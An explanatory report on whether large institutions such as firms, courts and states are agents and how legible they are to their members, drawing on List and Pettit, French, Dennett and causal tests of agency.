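# Whether large institutions are agents, and how well their members can understand and govern them

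## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Group agency is the idea that an organised group, such as a company, a court or a state, can itself hold beliefs, pursue goals and act, in addition to whatever its members believe, want and do. People take this idea for granted when they say that a bank wants to expand abroad or that a ministry believes its own forecasts. Much of social science also relies on it. Economists model the firm as maximising expected profit given its beliefs about the market, and game theorists writing about the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players, each with its own aims and expectations about the other.

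Philosophers disagree about whether talk of institutions acting is literally true. Group-agent realism is the view that some groups are literally agents. Individualism is the view that only individual people act, and that such talk is shorthand for what people do. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), Christian List, who is a realist, quotes a well-known statement of individualism by Anthony Quinton. For Quinton, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law only means that all or most industrial workers are.

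A separate question is how well the members of an institution can understand it. A nurse in a large hospital, an official in a tax office and a citizen of a state each play a small part in an institution whose conduct affects them. They may or may not be able to tell what it is doing, why, or what would make it stop. How well they can tell is usually called the institution's legibility, and this question would still need an answer even if philosophers settled whether institutions are agents.

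### Why agency and legibility are separate questions

An agent can be opaque. People treated one another as agents for millennia while knowing nothing about the visual cortex or the cerebellum. A large firm may be similarly opaque to its own staff. Seen from a distance, it pursues profit fairly steadily, but no single employee can follow how it makes decisions.

A social arrangement can also be easy to understand without being an agent. Nobody supposes that Britain's rule of driving on the left has beliefs or wants anything, but every driver there knows the rule, knows why some such rule is needed, and has a fair idea of what changing it would involve (Sweden switched sides overnight in 1967).

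Evidence on one question therefore does not settle the other. A firm might be an agent whether its members understand it very well or not at all. The two questions are still related, because members can often predict an institution with stable goals from those goals alone, much as a chess player predicts an opponent without knowing anything about the opponent's brain. This gives members a rough idea of what the institution will do and why, but much less idea of what would change it.

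### Institutions, crowds, markets and generations

Sociologists use "institution" broadly, for the family, the English language and capitalism as well as for universities and governments. The narrower sense that matters for agency is an organised group with roles and rules that persists while its members change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes such a body as a structure of differentiated roles with people in them. Tasks and the rules for performing them define each role. The roles depend on one another, so a judge, for example, cannot pass sentence until someone has brought a charge and someone has convicted the defendant. The roles usually form a hierarchy, and because they matter to a society they tend to outlast any one generation of occupants. An informal culture, such as a habit of secrecy or loyalty to colleagues, also grows around the written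 rules and may shape what people do as much as the rules do.

A crowd has none of this structure. List imagines a freak accident in which pedestrians converge unforeseeably in a town centre and people are hurt in the resulting stampede. No pedestrian did anything wrong, and the group is too unstructured to have done anything wrong either. Peter French, an American philosopher who did much to start the modern debate, distinguished an aggregate, which is merely a collection of people, from a conglomerate, which is an organisation whose identity is not exhausted by the identities of the people in it.

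The distinction is less tidy than French's terms suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), Larry May and Raimo Tuomela would hold mobs collectively responsible for the harm they do, and Virginia Held would sometimes blame a set of strangers who stand by during an assault they could have stopped together. But Held's argument rather supports the distinction, because she blames the bystanders for failing to organise themselves into a group that could act. In these arguments, all three philosophers address who may bear blame, and none says that a crowd has a way of reaching decisions.

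Markets are harder to classify because they have rules, often elaborate ones. But a market has no role whose holder decides on behalf of the whole. Buyers and sellers each pursue their own ends, and a price results. When a journalist writes that the market has lost faith in a currency, Quinton's translation seems about right: enough traders have lost faith in it to move the price. By contrast, the company that runs a stock exchange is an institution in the full sense, since it has a board, staff and a budget.

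A generation fails the definition in a different way, because it cannot keep going by replacing its members, as an institution does. It is a fixed set of people, defined by date of birth, that shrinks until nobody is left. It also has no offices and no procedure for settling what it thinks, so a claim that the young distrust banks can only be a claim about most or many young people. List is willing to accept Quinton's view of the working class on the same grounds, and bases his own case for realism on companies, courts and states.

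### Agent, legal person, moral agent: the case of one ferry company

The case of Townsend Thoresen, a company that ran car ferries across the English Channel, shows the differences between three terms that people often confuse. In 1987 one of its ships, the Herald of Free Enterprise, sank on the way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. The official inquiry found very bad safety standards and sloppiness throughout the company. Yet no individual bore legal responsibility close to the scale of the harm. List uses the example, originally Philip Pettit's, to introduce what he calls a responsibility gap, a harm for which no individual can fairly bear full responsibility.

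No one disputes that the company was a legal person. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Companies have this status for practical reasons, because a ferry operator must be able to own ships, employ crews, sign contracts and appear in court. We cannot infer from something's legal status whether it has beliefs or goals. Indian law recognises deities as legal persons, but in most countries a dog is not one, although it plainly wants things and goes after them.

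Whether a company is an agent depends on how it works. An agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on both. List made this definition general so that the same test would apply to people, animals, robots, AI systems and groups, and he thinks organised companies pass it fairly easily. A ferry company keeps records of bookings and of its rivals' fares, aims at a profit, and uses the records to adjust its sailings towards that aim. An individualist would reply that clerks keep the records, directors want the profit and crews sail the ships, which leaves nothing for the company itself to do. The test may also be too easy, since on List's reading even a thermostat passes, and philosophers disagree about how demanding it should be.

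A moral agent is an agent that can grasp moral reasons and bear responsibility for its acts. Most animals are agents but not moral agents, because they pursue goals but cannot judge that an action is wrong and hold back for that reason. List sets three conditions for holding something responsible. It must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and be guided by them, have reasonable access to the information those judgments require, and have control over what it chooses. He argues that whether a company meets the first condition depends on its design. For Townsend Thoresen, the question is whether it had any procedure for turning a worry about safety into a judgment that a practice was wrong, and that judgment into a change in the practice. It may not have had one. List accepts the implication that a company that fell short of the conditions should never have been allowed to run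 a ferry service.

On List's view, being a moral agent does not give a company moral claims of its own. He holds that only beings with subjective experience, or the potential for it, matter in themselves, and that companies almost certainly have neither. Companies' rights are therefore derivative, since people grant them to serve human interests and can withdraw any that do not. Some readers thought French's work had helped lead to *Citizens United* (2010), in which the US Supreme Court protected political spending by corporations. French replied that the majority opinion did not represent his position.

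### What legibility means

Legibility is how well someone can tell what an institution is doing, why, and what would change it. Someone may understand one of these without the others. A clerk may know that every purchase needs two signatures and that the rule was adopted after a fraud, but not know which committee could repeal it. Legibility also comes in degrees and varies with the observer. A ferry company's finance director may understand its accounts better than a deckhand does, but know less about what happens on the car deck. Publishing documents does not guarantee legibility, since a member may have access to all the minutes and memos and still be unable to say why the institution did what it did.

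The term comes from *Seeing Like a State*, in which the political scientist James C. Scott described how rulers make a population readable to themselves, with cadastral maps that record who holds which land, standard weights and measures, and an official language. This report uses it for the opposite relation, how readable an institution is to its members, meaning its employees, officials or citizens. A state can make its population readable without becoming readable to its own members. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong separated states that can read their societies from states that cannot, and remarked that neither sort had been much good at constraining its own functionaries. A government that holds a file on every household may still have little control over its own officials, and its citizens may have less.

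### A short history of the question

By the late Roman Republic, lawyers treated municipalities and certain associations as persons with legal standing. The philosophical question is usually traced to Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) presented the state as an authorised representative. Subjects transfer their agency to a sovereign, whose will and acts then count as theirs. Around 1900 many psychologists went further and posited group minds to explain the behaviour of crowds and states. These theories fell out of favour. According to PhilPapers' *Collective Mentality*, they required implausibly little for something to have a mind and posited too many entities. Individualists also criticised ideas of collective agency. Max Weber argued in 1914 that groups cannot form intentions, and that nobody can tell a truly collective action from the same action done by many people. In 1948 H. D.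 Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous".

French revived the question in 1979 with "The Corporation as a Moral Person". He based his argument on what he called the corporate internal decision structure, rather than on a group mind. This structure consists of the chart that sets out who has authority over what and the rules by which people recognise a decision as the company's own. French argued that a company with such a structure acts intentionally. John Danley, an early critic, objected that official structures do not reflect how companies really decide things. In *Group agency*, which set the terms for most later discussion, List and Pettit (2011) argue that there really are group agents over and above their members. They try to show this with the tools of economics and social choice theory, the formal study of how groups combine individual views into a decision.

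### What hangs on the answers

The agency question most immediately affects whom to sanction. A legislature can fine any legal person, but whether the fine is a deserved punishment depends partly on whether that legal person is a moral agent. If Townsend Thoresen was a moral agent, a court could fairly have fined it or restricted its operations, whatever the court concluded about any captain or manager. If only people act, a fine on the company falls on its owners and perhaps its staff, many of whom did nothing wrong, and it needs some other defence, such as deterrence. Individualists also worry that blaming the company lets guilty individuals off. List answers that the company's responsibility does not cancel that of individuals, or the reverse. Managers who carried out a policy, directors who authorised it and founders who designed the organisation can each bear their own share.

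The case for holding a company responsible has to come from evidence that it meets the conditions for responsibility, and the size of a disaster is not such evidence. One argument for realism uses the ferry case to claim that the company must be to blame because someone must be and no individual is. List rejects this argument, although he would welcome its conclusion. A shortfall of blame may simply be an unfortunate fact, as it is with the stampede.

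What to reform depends on whether an institution's conduct comes mainly from its people or its procedures. Replacing the people in charge is the remedy if the conduct comes mainly from them, but if it comes mainly from procedures, the institution will stay much as it was, because their successors will take over the same roles under the same rules. Real cases mix the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the British government in the Second World War, which reflected its own structure and, to some extent, Churchill's character. List proposes a reform of procedures. He would have the law require powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show, before they receive a charter or a licence, that they have working arrangements for making moral judgments and acting on them.

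Finally, members have an interest in knowing how much they can expect to control, and for them the two questions are connected. Suppose a committee decides by majority and a motion passes by five votes. No member who voted for it could have stopped it by voting the other way, however well she understood the issue. Any influence she had would have come from persuading colleagues beforehand, for example, or from getting the motion redrafted or the voting rule changed. To use that influence, she would have had to know where the decision was really taking shape. She probably would know this in a committee of a dozen people, but it is much less clear that she or anyone else would know it in a ministry of forty thousand.

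## Tests for whether something is an agent

Whether a ministry or a firm counts as an agent depends partly on the test, and people working on different problems have proposed different tests. List and Pettit look at what internal states a thing has and what those states do. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, asked whether an observer can predict the thing by treating it as rational. A group of computer scientists, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, ask how it would behave if its actions had different effects. Under all three tests, people are agents and rocks are not, but the results differ for some of the cases in between.

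### The functional test

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List turns his general definition of an agent into a test. The system must have states that encode how things are and states that encode how it would like things to be, and it must be able to act on both. A person passes if they believe there is tea in the kitchen, want tea and go there to get it. The test is functional because it concerns what a state does, whatever its material. A ledger entry can serve as a belief if it changes when the facts change and guides what the system does next.

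List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a small robot on wheels. In a version Pettit gives elsewhere, the robot moves around a surface and sets upright any bottles that have fallen over. The bottles vary in size, shape, distance and angle, so no fixed sequence of movements would work. The robot has to register where each bottle is, drive up to it, grasp it and lift it. An observer who sees it succeed repeatedly as conditions change has good reason to say that it has a goal and represents the bottles' positions. A machine that swung its arm through the same arc every ten seconds might occasionally right a bottle, but it would not have that goal.

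A group passes the test if its organisation gives it the same sort of flexibility. List points out that its members may fight bitterly over what the group should aim at, and it still counts as an agent so long as an observer needs to treat it as one to explain what it does. Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent. When workers strike, or villagers get together to provide something they all need, List holds that only the individuals are agents, even if they share an intention.

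### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer taking the design stance ignores the physical makeup and assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, being a believer is just being reliably predictable in this way.

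Predictions from the intentional stance are often coarse. A chess player usually has many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering, so the stance narrows the options without always identifying the move. It cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but it may support a confident bet that he will not buy shares in utilities today. Most predictions about institutions are similarly coarse. An outsider can often predict that a finance ministry will oppose a new spending programme, but hardly ever the words its officials will use.

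The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this makes agency depend on the observer's ignorance. Suppose Martians understood physics so well that they could predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to humans, so it seems that to them humans would not be agents. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors could have used countless different finger movements and tones of voice with the same effect on the market. Someone who predicted the actual movements but did not see that the others would have worked equally well would miss this pattern, which exists whether or not anyone notices it. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

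### The causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices.

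Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and steps left or right. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. If it steps left, the chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1 and lets the mouse discover this over repeated trials. Stepping left is now better, and a mouse that switches has adapted its policy. It should also switch if *q* stays at 0.9 but a change in the ice lowers *p* to 0.25, because it will then usually slip the opposite way. In general, stepping right is better whenever (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) is positive.

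Kenton and colleagues also cut causal links to find out what the mouse is after, because adaptation alone does not show this. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means. If the experimenter makes its steps affect nothing at all, it should stop responding to changes in both the ice and the cheese. Anything that still responded then would be reacting to some ordinary physical influence, and the procedure would not classify it as a decision.

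Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions, goals and agents under certain assumptions. One is that every agent always makes the best available choice, which no firm does. The experiments also require someone to vary the relevant facts, make the system aware of the change and wait for its behaviour to settle. This is feasible with a mouse and easier with software. With a firm, an observer usually has to wait for a law or a market to change, and may get only one trial.

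### Four cases

Suppose a firm installs heat pumps, and the government has announced that it will stop subsidising them in six months. The table compares this firm with a thermostat, a crowd on a beach and a wheat market.

| | Functional test | Intentional stance | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Passes, barely | Adds nothing to a description of the mechanism | Fails alone, passes together with its designers |
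| Crowd on a beach | Fails | Fails, except briefly during a rescue | Fails, except during a rescue |
| Wheat market | Fails | Adds little to supply and demand | Depends on whether the model includes the traders' decisions |
| Firm about to lose a subsidy | Passes | Passes | Passes if it changes its plans because of the effect on its profit |

The firm uses forecasts to pursue a profit target. Someone who knows only the target and the date the subsidy ends can predict that the firm will press customers to order early, put off permanent hires and perhaps lobby for an extension, without knowing any manager's name. What matters for the causal test is that the firm changes its plans because it knows that installing a heat pump will soon earn it less. A fall in orders after the deadline would not show this, since things that are not agents also respond to outside forces, as a rock does when someone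 kicks it. Better evidence would be the firm dropping most of these preparations after learning that its own model of heat pump had never qualified for the subsidy. How consistently real firms behave like this is an empirical matter.

The causal test is the strictest of the three when applied to a thermostat. A thermostat minimally meets the functional conditions, because its sensor tracks the temperature, its setting serves as a goal and its switch acts on the room. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently. The same reasoning applies to some institutions, such as a benefits office that uses a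 fixed formula and would keep using it if the payments began to harm recipients. The office is not an agent under this test, though its clerks are, and the office together with a legislature that amends the formula might be.

The tests disagree in a different way about the crowd on the beach. On an ordinary afternoon the crowd fails all of them. It thins out when rain begins, but each bather's wish to stay dry is enough to predict that. Suppose a swimmer gets into trouble and the bathers form a human chain to reach her. They share a goal, and if the current carried her sideways they would move the chain. The causal test would treat them as one agent, because its procedure merges any agents that have the same goal. Kenton and colleagues describe the same result for a robot that tries to get a person whatever the person wants. The procedure treats the robot and the person as a single agent,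 which they consider a mistake that future work should fix. On the functional test the bathers are still several agents acting jointly, like List's strikers, because as a group they have no means of taking up a new goal or keeping track of anything beyond this emergency.

In the wheat market, prices carry information about scarcity, but only the traders have goals, and supply and demand predict the price about as well as treating the market as having expectations. The causal test's answer changes with what the model includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if a modeller leaves out a decision but includes something it directly affects, the procedure will label the effect as a decision. A model that includes the traders' choices therefore contains many agents, while one with only harvests, prices and sales might contain a single agent whose decision is the price. An individualist can likewise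 object that the firm's pricing may look like the firm's decision only because the modeller left out the managers.

### Whether the tests admit too much

Dennett pointed out how widely the intentional stance applies. It works for clams, which will not relax their grip until they are "convinced" that danger has passed, and for apple trees, which growers should choose for their caution in concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Dennett also considered the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One can predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, so if successful prediction were enough to make something an agent, everything would be one.

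Dennett answered that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives no new predictive power, since everyone already knew it would stay put and the desire was made up to fit. This answer helps less with the thermostat, which does do things. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that an explanation by beliefs and goals should unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. These episodes have in common that the animal wants food, but physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to only them. A thermostat would fail the test because it closes its switch by the same mechanism every time. A firm would probably pass, since it can respond to the end of a subsidy through a board decision, a hiring freeze or a salesman's phone calls, which have little in common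 except their purpose.

Another reply is that agency comes in degrees. Dennett was willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but even these are hardly about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different equipment. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do unchanged, and more reason to say that its internal states are about a particular room and its temperature.

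On this scale a large firm ranks well above a thermostat. It learns about its customers from sales, complaints and surveys, and can respond in many ways. Its planning department, unlike a thermostat, could not be switched to regulating a water tank. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the thermostat much less of a problem for realists. But a court deciding whether to hold a company responsible needs a cutoff, and the scale does not provide one. Some biologists would also say that no number of extra sensors could make a thermostat an agent, because it does not maintain itself.

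### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Whether the market counted as an agent depended on the choice of variables, and every test may have the same problem. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice that the system itself does not dictate. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

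The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary problem with a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on how the person is using it. Someone studying a firm must similarly decide whether its contractors and franchisees belong to it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the source of an action depends on which variables the causal model includes. Goals are even harder to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a system indifferent between all outcomes might do anything. A firm that raises its prices whenever its costs rise is adapting if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its pricing formula does. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to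 later work.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information from outside, and reserving agency for those capable of the highest class.

The objection is too quick, because a result can depend on a choice of frame and still be objective once someone has made the choice, as Dennett said of the intentional stance. Given a list of variables, an experiment could in principle settle whether a firm adapts its prices. For institutions, however, realists and individualists disagree about which variables to list. If a model of the heat-pump firm includes each manager's decisions, the test will identify the managers as agents. If the model includes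 only the firm's prices, costs and profits, the test may identify a single agent, the firm. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they care about and know how to measure and change, but both models could meet that standard. The causal test is therefore quite useful for distinguishing a firm from a rock, but of little use for deciding between realism and individualism.

### Agents made of agents

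Perhaps both models are right, and the firm is an agent whose parts are also agents. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in machine learning, a system made up of an actor and a critic. The critic's only goal is to estimate accurately how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor's only goal is to choose the action the critic rates most highly. A detailed model of the system therefore contains two agents, neither of which aims at high reward, while a coarser model contains a single agent that does. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

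Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems that combine humans and AIs, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that AI safety research lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. He means cases where it is useful to treat at least two layers as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. He has no settled account of which collections qualify, and in practice relies on Dennett's stances.

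Kulveit's main requirement is that the theory represent wholes and parts as the same type of object, which much existing theory does not do. For example, a model might start with agents who vote and end with a contract as the result. A contract has no beliefs or goals, and the modeller cannot use it as a member of a larger group. Kulveit also wants the theory to allow different beliefs at different levels, so that a company might represent its market differently than any of its employees do. It should also allow goals that concern another level, as when a company aims to make its staff more loyal. He hopes for something comparable to game theory, which gave a common mathematical form to scattered knowledge about war, gambling and board games.

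Kulveit is most interested in active inference, a theory from neuroscience, as a candidate. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he explained that on this theory the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and tries to reduce its errors, either by revising the prediction or by changing the world to match it. Someone who predicts that she will soon be holding a cup of tea can make the prediction true by picking up the cup. The theory therefore treats beliefs and goals as the same sort of thing, which is why it appeals to someone looking for a single type of object at every level. Kulveit added that the mathematics is unfinished, and compared it to quantum physics in the 1920s.

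Any such theory has to allow for groups that are not agents even though their members are. Say that a choice reveals intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Each player's choice can reveal intent, because tossing is the best choice for a player who wants the two results to differ and thinks the other would match any fixed choice. But if we treat the pair as one agent, it has no opponent to outguess. Tossing both coins gives each of the four possible results a probability of one quarter, and the average value of the four results cannot exceed the value of the best one. The pair could always do at least as well by choosing that best result, so no preferences make tossing its single best choice, and the pair's choice cannot reveal intent.

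Critics of Kulveit's programme doubt that describing an agent as a composite of smaller agents is very useful. A human mind can be described this way, but they argue that its parts are not much like agents and that the description explains little that a simpler one would not. They also doubt that one formalism could cover so many cases, since researchers in economics and politics usually understand a complex system by combining several partial tools. The objection about minds applies Dennett's lectern test to the parts, and it may well be correct. It is less convincing for firms. If a firm pays its sales department by volume, the department's goal predicts discounts that the firm's interest in profit does not. A composite description is useful when the parts have goals that conflict with the goal of the whole, as is common in large organisations.

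Even people who agree that a firm is an agent may have different kinds of agent in mind. An economist can describe an ant colony as a market, in which strong scent trails attract workers as high prices attract sellers. A biologist may see the colony as a single organism that regulates itself, and a cognitive scientist may see it as a system that stores and processes information. Each field may have developed its concept of an agent by solving its own prediction problems. If so, researchers could trace how these concepts descend from one another, as biologists do with species, and might learn which ones they can safely combine.

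These differences matter when people judge how well a firm is doing. An economist might find that a firm run entirely by AI systems obeys the rules, responds to prices and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist might find that it pursues its stated objective without error. Someone who studies cooperation might find that it is driving its competitors into a race that will leave everyone worse off, and a biologist might find that it has cut its reserves so far that one shock could destroy it. All four could be right about the facts, because each applies a different standard for how well an agent works. A regulator who consulted only the economist would miss the problems that the last two found.

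## How a group can hold judgments that its members do not

An individualist could accept everything the economist, the biologist and the others found about the AI-run firm and still say that an ordinary firm's judgments only summarise what its people think. To answer this, realists need to show that a group can hold a judgment that its members do not. Their best-known argument starts from a puzzle about courts with several judges.

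### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The law requires them to find the defendant liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant did what it forbade. Judge A thinks both conditions hold. Judge B thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. Judge C thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but the contract was never valid.

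| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority views in the bottom row contradict one another. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant is not liable. If they vote on the two issues and then apply the law to the results, the defendant is liable. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who had earlier named this the doctrinal paradox, point out that both procedures give the same result in most cases. When the results differ, judges have little to guide them. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) quote Kornhauser and Sager as admitting that there is "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed".

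Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma because groups other than courts also vote on connected questions. The problem can arise when a group votes on just three claims, if any two of them can be true together but all three cannot. For the court, these claims are that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable.

The votes can be months apart. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend less on everything else. Every member may have a budget that adds up. But if one wants the tax cut without the defence spending and another wants the reverse, the party may vote for both and then against the savings needed to pay for them.

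### Why no voting rule solves the problem

List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule, meaning a procedure that turns members' judgments into a group judgment, can meet all of the following conditions.

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every combination of judgments that members might hold, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed (the last condition below explains these terms).
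- Anonymity: the result must stay the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim must depend only on members' judgments on that claim, and must depend on them in the same way for every claim.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments must be complete (for each claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts any claim before it that follows from others it has accepted).

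The theorem is that no rule meets all of these conditions when two or more people vote on at least two independent claims and on whether both are true.

The case of the three judges is enough to show why. Anonymity requires the court's judgment on a claim to depend only on how many judges accept it, and systematicity requires the same number to produce the same result for every claim. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a valid contract and a breach, so the court must accept all three claims or reject all three.

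If the court accepts all three propositions, it accepts that there was a valid contract and that there was a breach, so deductive closure commits it to accepting that there were both. But it has also accepted that there were not both, which is a contradiction. If the court rejects all three, it rejects the claim that there were not both, so completeness requires it to accept that there were both a valid contract and a breach. It follows that the contract was valid, which the court has rejected.

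The argument does not depend on majority rule. A court that required two thirds of the votes, required unanimity, or always sided with the minority would still break one of the conditions. The argument also extends to larger groups. Larger odd-numbered courts can be formed by adding pairs of judges, one who accepts both the contract and the breach and one who accepts neither. Each pair adds one vote to each of the three claims, so their totals stay equal. If the number of judges is even, half might think there were both a valid contract and a breach, while the other half deny this. These two opposite claims have equal support, so the court must accept both or neither.

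In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) calls this theorem the first of many and presents a later, more general result that specialists now regard as canonical. List and Pettit conceded that systematicity is more open to dispute than their other conditions on the rule. Many groups treat some questions differently from others, and the realist argument depends on what happens when they do.

### What a group can give up

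A group that wants consistent judgments has to give up at least one of the other conditions. It might limit the range of opinions it has to deal with. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting gives consistent judgments if the members can stand in a line so that, on every claim, all those who accept it are to one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every vote, so the group's judgments match hers and are consistent because hers are. The three judges cannot form such a line. On each question a different judge disagrees with the other two and would have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends. Discussion may sometimes change members' views so that they can form such a line, but a group cannot count on it.

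A group could drop anonymity and let one person decide everything. In a milder version, a chair steps in only when the votes conflict, and members can appeal. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies work roughly like this, with directors who keep the company's positions consistent and shareholders who can revolt.

A group could also leave some questions undecided. A group that votes on *k* claims will never contradict itself if it accepts only claims that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The court votes on three claims, so it would need more than two thirds, which means seven votes on a bench of nine and all three on a bench of three. Judges A, B and C do not all agree on any of the claims, so they could not decide the case. List and Pettit also consider groups that tolerate contradictions or do not draw conclusions from what they accept, but they doubt that such judgments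 could guide action.

The most important option for group agency is to give up systematicity and vote only on premises. The group chooses some questions as premises, votes on each, and deduces its answers to the remaining questions from the results. The three judges would then find the defendant liable, although two of them think he is not.

A group can even make a decision that every member thinks is wrong. List and Pettit imagine a company owned by its workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers doubts a different one of these conditions. Each condition therefore passes by two votes to one, and the company decides to give up the pay rise, although every worker thinks it should not.

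Members of a group may disagree about which questions to treat as premises. A worker who is certain that the pay cut would be a mistake could conclude from this that one of the three premises must be false. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes a procedure that does not fix the premises in advance. Members vote on each question as it arises and check the result against their earlier votes. If they find a conflict, they identify the votes that cause it and discuss which to reject. The three judges might end up denying that the contract was valid, denying that it was breached, or accepting liability. Unless the discussion has changed a judge's mind, the court will then hold a view that two of its three judges reject.

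### French's internal decision structure

Few companies formally vote on premises and conclusions, but French's corporate internal decision structure, with its chart of authority and its recognition rules, serves a similar purpose. He compared the chart to the list of pieces in chess and the rules to the moves each piece can make. Some recognition rules are procedural and specify, for example, who must approve a contract. Others concern policy, so that people inside the company recognise a decision as the company's partly because it fits its general policy.

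French imagined three executives at the oil company Gulf Oil deciding whether it should join a uranium cartel. They have many reports from lower levels of the company, which other people have revised until little remains of any one author's personal motives. The executives vote, and because the company's rules authorise this procedure, their vote is also the company's decision. French held that even if one of them voted yes because of a bribe, the company's reason for joining could still be a business reason, based on its policies and the reports.

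In such a structure, settled policy acts as a premise for later decisions. The political party could ignore in September what it had decided in January, but a company with policy rules must make each new decision consistent with its existing policies or openly change them. A chart also assigns different questions to different people, which can produce the workers' result without a vote. Suppose a manufacturer lets its engineers decide whether a part is unsafe and its lawyers decide whether an unsafe part would require a recall. The engineers think the part is unsafe but doesn't require a recall. The lawyers think an unsafe part would require a recall but that this part is safe. Nobody thinks the company should recall the part, but its rules commit it to doing so.

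Danley objects that official structures do not reflect how companies really decide things. The realist argument requires some practice of checking new decisions against old ones, but this can be an informal habit that does not appear on the official chart. The objection does apply to a company whose directors do whatever they like and have someone write up the reasons afterwards, because its decision structure exists only on paper.

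### From the dilemma to a group agent

The realist argument has five steps.

1. An agent needs judgments that are consistent enough to act on, and a group with lasting purposes needs to keep them consistent as new questions arise.
2. No rule that treats all members alike and all claims alike can guarantee this by basing the group's judgment on each claim only on members' judgments on that claim.
3. Some groups nevertheless keep their judgments consistent, by letting premises, precedents or policies override votes.
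4. Such a group will sometimes hold a judgment that most or all of its members reject.
5. To explain and predict what the group does, an observer therefore has to attribute judgments to the group itself, and so treat it as an agent.

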